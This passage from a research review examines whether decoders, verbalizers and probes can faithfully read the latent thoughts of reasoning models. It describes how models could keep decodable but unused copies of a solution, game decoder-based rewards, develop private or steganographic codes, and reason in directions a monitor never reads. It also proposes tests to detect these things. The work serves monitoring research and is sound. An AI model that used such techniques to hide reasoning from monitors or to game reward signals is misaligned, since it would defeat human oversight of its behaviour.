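| SELR | Its loss | Llama, 1 billion | 42.5 | 64.1 |
| ATP-Latent | Its loss, then a reward | Llama, 1 billion | 42.3 | 52.3 |
| DLR, both stages | A reward | Qwen, 4 billion | 63.3 | 81.2 |

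All of these models are much less accurate than written reasoning, but so is Coconut, which has no decoder. The loss of accuracy comes from reasoning in latent thoughts, and making those thoughts readable has usually reduced it.

If the decoder is trained to follow the model but doesn't affect the model's training, the model isn't rewarded for making its thoughts look good when decoded. The decoder's output can still be misleading, because the decoder has learned from correct solutions and may fill in plausible steps where the thoughts are vague. Training the decoder this way also doesn't prevent the model from dropping a step that the answer doesn't need.

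When the decoder's loss also trains the model, dropping a step from the latent thoughts raises that loss. But the decoder is trained to reproduce the written solution, whether or not the model followed it. A thought has thousands of dimensions, so the model could store a readable copy of the solution in some of them and work out the answer from others, or from a shortcut in the question. The loss would be low and the decoded text would look right even if the model had reached its answer another way.

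RECAP provides some evidence of such unused copies. Patching the hidden states that the heads had made readable changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003. RECAP concludes that the method verifies what a hidden state stores, not what the model uses. But the word targets that Jin and colleagues tried made their model more responsive to edits, so supervising the steps can also lead a model to use them more.

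Rewarding the decoder's output carries the greatest risk. SIM-CoT's loss compares the output with a particular written step, whereas a coherence reward accepts any consistent equations, and DLR's accepts any text from which another model gets the right answer. With the decoder frozen, the model can raise its reward by finding vectors that decode well, without changing how it reaches the answer. Neither of the papers that use these rewards changed the decoded content to see whether the answer changed too, so the higher accuracy doesn't show whether the model reaches its answers differently or has only found vectors that decode well.

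A developer who wants the benefits of a decoder's loss could keep a second decoder that never influences the model, and compare the two. If the first decoder's readings improve during training and the second's don't, the model has probably adapted to the first. The developer would still need to swap thoughts between problems, because both decoders could be reading the same copy of the reasoning that the model doesn't use.

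### Verbalizers that learn to miss a word

A decoder can become unreliable even when it has no influence on the model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied activation oracles, verbalizers that answer questions about another model's hidden states. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Then they trained one oracle on the hidden states of the original model and others on those of the fine-tuned copies, using otherwise the same training data and procedure.

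The oracle trained on a model is not always the best at reading it. In the clearest case, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Models that had learned to refuse outright when asked about the secret were harder for every oracle to read, and the differences between oracles were much smaller.

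The gap depended on which secret word the oracle had been trained on. When a model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

A linear probe on the oracle's hidden states could still identify the secret word well above chance. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability, so the failure arises between the oracle's hidden states and its answer. Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact mechanism. One possibility is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but never helped answer the questions.

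The experiment covers only ordinary hidden states, one base model and five words. But the verbalizer fitted before fine-tuning read the fine-tuned model better than the one fitted afterwards, which complicates the usual advice to refit a decoder after every update. If reinforcement learning gave a model a persistent goal that affected all its hidden states, a verbalizer trained on those states might be the worst tool for finding that goal. Keeping the old verbalizer and comparing its answers with the new one's would be an easy precaution.

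*Train the Model, Not the Reader* cites a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues, *Introspective Coupling*, which found that training a model to explain itself can produce explanations that track changes in its behaviour, even though the supervision stays fixed. This may be because the explanation and the behaviour come from the same weights, so an update that changes one also changes the other. If so, this is a reason to prefer models like SELR to separate verbalizers. However, anyone can check an explanation of behaviour by running the model, while checking a model's account of its latent thoughts requires intervening on those thoughts. Zhao and colleagues did not report such an intervention for SELR.

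## Encoded and hidden content that a decoder can miss

Even an up-to-date decoder can miss content that the model uses. This can happen in four ways, only one of which involves concealment.

### Four kinds of unread content

When an old decoder reads a drifted code, its output often looks like noise. Suppose the logit lens used to show "30" for a thought, and after more training it shows a bracket, a line break and part of a French word. If swapping the thought still changes the answer as it did before, the thought probably still encodes 30, but in a new form.

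A private code is a convention between two components that were trained together. For example, Lee and colleagues' translation agents used "punk" to mean "child". An outside reader would take the word in its ordinary sense and misunderstand it.

A decoder can also miss content that it isn't designed to read. For example, a probe that checks whether an intermediate result is even may be right every time and still miss other information in the same vector, such as the model's estimate that the question is probably part of a test.

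Steganographic content has a plausible surface meaning that misleads the reader. For example, a chain of thought could look like notes on a recipe but carry the intermediate results of an unrelated calculation. Under the strict definition in *NEST* (2026), the text must also conceal that it hides anything. The equivalent for a latent thought would be a vector that decodes into a sound solution step but that later layers use for something else.

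Only steganographic content involves concealment, and even then the model may not intend to deceive anyone. In the earlier example, a penalty on the label "multiply" favoured a rotation that made the probe output "add" for both operations, and this could happen without any intent to deceive.

### How much a vector can hold

A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can store up to

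4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

which is as much as nearly 4,000 words chosen freely from that vocabulary.

The usable capacity is far lower. To use all of it, later layers would have to respond differently to many vectors that differ only in the last digits of a few numbers. If the model could reliably distinguish only two levels of each number, the capacity would fall to 4,096 bits, or about 250 words. The model also has to learn to write the information into the vector and read it out.

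*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measured how much text language models can recover from vectors optimized to encode it. Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. That is less than a quarter of the theoretical limit of about 1,931 tokens for one of its 2,048-number vectors. The 448 figure overstates the information in each vector, because a language model can predict much of an ordinary text by itself.

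A latent thought probably holds much less than the experimenters' vectors, because the model has to produce it in a single pass, whereas they could keep adjusting each vector until it fitted its text. But a decoder that returns one short equation per thought could still miss a lot.

### What probes and word lists leave out

A linear probe's score depends only on the vector's component along the direction of the probe's weights, so a vector of 4,096 numbers can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. The earlier probe for "add" and "multiply" subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so it gives both (1, 0) and (6, 5) a score of +1. The model could use the difference between those two vectors to encode information that the probe misses. Ten probes would still leave at least 4,086 directions unread, although many may hold nothing the model uses.

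The logit lens covers more directions, because an output layer with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns normally responds to all of them. Someone with all 100,000 scores could in principle work out the vector exactly, but people usually look at only the top few words. An ordered list of ten words carries at most about 166 bits, and two thoughts can share the same list while differing in thousands of lower scores. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI version of Llama, the top 5,000 tokens were needed to cover 90% of the probability, so a list of ten leaves out a great deal.

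A verbalizer may also miss information that a model represents but can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that such "unverbalizable" information exists. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the hidden states.

A monitor may not need to read all of a model's reasoning. Schulz argues that, for written reasoning, it's enough if the model can't reason about a dangerous action without the monitor noticing. Applying this argument to latent thoughts would require evidence that such reasoning can't take place in the directions the monitor doesn't read. That evidence is much harder to get than evidence that a probe is accurate.

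### Testing a verbalizer for private codes

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* used ordinary hidden states from its small story models to test whether a verbalizer and its reconstructor develop private codes. A program wrote each story by filling a template with a character, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. The verbalizer read a hidden state from the middle of the story, before the activity, so the experimenters knew what that state could and couldn't contain.

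The test begins with a reconstruction score. If h is the hidden state and ĥ the version rebuilt from the description, the score is

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine between rebuilt vectors and mismatched hidden states. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experimenters then change a single claim in the description, rebuild the vector and see how far the score falls. A clear drop means that the reconstruction depends on the claim. If the claim is also false, it may be part of a private code.

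In one story, Mia was in the forest with a compass. The verbalizer's description, which scored 0.94, placed her at the market with a mirror. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, while changing Mia's name, which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstruction also depended on a false claim that Mia goes on to paint, when the story had not yet mentioned any activity.

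The last step is to replace the reconstructor with an independent one that has never seen this verbalizer's descriptions. If "market" works only as a convention between the verbalizer and the original reconstructor, the new reconstructor should depend on it much less.

All five standard runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In the affected parts of the descriptions, 53% to 89% of claims mattered for the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% mattered for the independent one. True claims still mattered for the independent reconstructor, so it wasn't simply worse. None of the five runs with RECAP produced this kind of wording.

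A larger verbalizer, for Qwen-2.5-7B, produced descriptions that scored 0.84, but the test found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims. That 2% is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the score, while masking its content words left only 4%, so the score came mostly from the general topic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden content in their verbalizers for Claude models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow during training. They still think enough optimization pressure would probably produce hidden content. In some early runs without the warm-up, reconstruction improved even though the descriptions were garbled.

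Translating the text into French can reveal a code that relies on exact phrasing, but it would probably miss one that uses "market" to mean "forest", because the translation would still contain the French word for "market". An independent reconstructor is a better check for that kind of code.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the vector. A false description can identify it as well as a true one. Longer training may not help, since Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that all their measures improved early in training but that extended training could make verbalizers worse at some auditing tasks.

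### Usable information and the steganographic gap

How much information a reader can get from a message depends on what the reader can compute. A Coconut-style thought follows exactly from the question and the model's weights, so a reader with both and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it. It can still help a real model, which would otherwise have to repeat the calculation.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore measure usable information, which is the improvement that a message brings to a particular kind of reader. If U is the best accuracy that such a reader can reach, then

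I = U(task and message) − U(task alone)

They compare a Receiver, which can decode any hidden content, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between them, and dividing it by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalized version:

gap = I_Receiver − I_Sentinel

normalized gap = 1 − I_Sentinel / I_Receiver

Suppose both models get 40% of the questions right without the message. With it, the Receiver gets 90% right and the Sentinel 55%. The message raises the Receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 15, a gap of 35 points. Dividing that gap by the Receiver's 50-point gain gives a normalized gap of 0.70, which means the Sentinel can't use 70% of what helps the Receiver.

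In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips while reasoning in codewords. The reasoning text raised the Receiver's accuracy by 52 points. It raised the accuracy of a Sentinel with access to half the codewords by 37 points, for a normalized gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had access to none of them.

The steganographic gap can't distinguish steganographic content from a drifted or private code, because any text that the Receiver understands better than the Sentinel produces a positive gap, whether or not the text looks innocent. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably.

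The gap also depends on the Sentinel and the task. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason about the text reduced the gap. A weaker Sentinel sometimes produced a negative gap, because it had more to gain from whatever reasoning it could read. The same text could be equally useful to both models for predicting the answer, but much less useful to the Sentinel for detecting whether the writer knew it was being tested.

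A text can also hide information when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications that conveyed the applicant's nationality without mentioning it. Any capable model could pick up the cues, so the Sentinel learned at least as much from them as the Receiver did, and the gap was not positive.

### Replacing latent thoughts with their descriptions

The steganographic gap requires a message that both models can read, but a Sentinel can't normally take another model's latent thoughts as input. It can read only the decoder's text. A matching test for latent thoughts would turn that text back into vectors and check whether the original model can still use them:

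1. Run the model on a question, and record its latent thoughts and its answer.
2. Decode the thoughts into text without showing the decoder the question.
3. Give only this text to a separately trained encoder, which produces replacement vectors.
4. Put these vectors in place of all the original thoughts, and let the model answer again.

A decoder that saw the question could solve the problem itself and write steps that the thoughts never contained. The encoder has to be independent for the same reason as the reconstructor in the test for private codes. Replacing all the thoughts together matters because a model can keep copies of the same value at several positions, as Liang and Pan found.

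The experimenters also need a baseline, such as the model's accuracy when average vectors from other problems replace its thoughts. Suppose the model gets 60% of the questions right with its own thoughts, 20% with the averages and 50% with the replacement vectors. The share of the thoughts' benefit that survives is

(50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 75%

and the remaining 25% is lost. If average vectors work as well as the real thoughts, as they did in the chess model, there is no benefit to lose and the test can't reveal anything.

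A loss shows that the replacement vectors lack something the model needs. The decoder may have missed it because the decoder is out of date or never reads the relevant directions. But the encoder could also have failed to turn a good description into a usable vector, or the replacements could disrupt the model just because they differ from its usual thoughts. This ambiguity is a serious problem in practice, since even the autoencoders for Claude models rebuilt ordinary hidden states only approximately.

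Two controls would help explain a loss of accuracy when the original thoughts are replaced. Experimenters could add random errors to the original thoughts, as large as the errors in the replacements, and see whether accuracy falls by as much. They could also give the encoder correct descriptions for problems where they already know what each thought holds. If the model still fails with those, the encoder is probably at fault. Even if both controls rule out these explanations, the loss would not be evidence of concealment, because a drifted code or a direction the decoder does not read could cause it just as easily.

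If accuracy holds up, the decoded text was sufficient for the task, but it may not match what the thought encoded. The decoder could have corrected the model's mistakes. If a thought encoded 8 × 5 = 45 and the decoder wrote 40, the model might now get the right answer. The experimenters should therefore also check whether the model repeats its original wrong answers. The test can't detect content that doesn't affect the answer either. For example, a thought could encode that the model is being tested without causing any errors in its sums. Detecting that would require a task where this information affects the answer.

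No published study appears to have applied this test to latent thoughts, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried part of it on hidden states. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed about half the time.

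Replacing the hidden state outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the experimenters made it at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning. So a substitution can also fail because it was made at the wrong layer.

### Evidence on steganographic reasoning

Learning to reason inside innocuous text appears to be much harder than learning to hide a message there. Hiding a message only requires a model to encode something it already knows, whereas reasoning requires it to recover what it encoded earlier, work out the next step and encode the result while keeping the surface text convincing.

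*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared how models learn to hide messages in text with how they learn to hide reasoning in it. With supervised training on worked examples, hiding reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps to learn as hiding messages, and some models never learned it within the experiment's limits. With prompting or reinforcement learning, models hid their reasoning on only one task, where the surface text made hiding information unusually easy. On that task, a large model learned to do so even when training rewarded only the final answer, while a smaller model did not. *NEST* also found that current frontier models can't reason this way when prompted to.

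OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in the model's chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI concludes from its current evaluations that Astra cannot hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

All of this evidence concerns written reasoning and may not carry over to latent thoughts. Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to do the hidden calculation and write the surface text in the same pass. A model reasoning in latent thoughts doesn't have this difficulty, because it has no surface text to write. It also has less need for misleading text, since a decoder can fail to read latent content even when nothing disguises it.

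If training rewards the model for what a decoder reports, as ATP-Latent and DLR do, a misleading readable solution becomes more useful. Such a solution may also be easier to learn in a vector than in text, because a vector can hold it alongside the calculation that the model actually uses.
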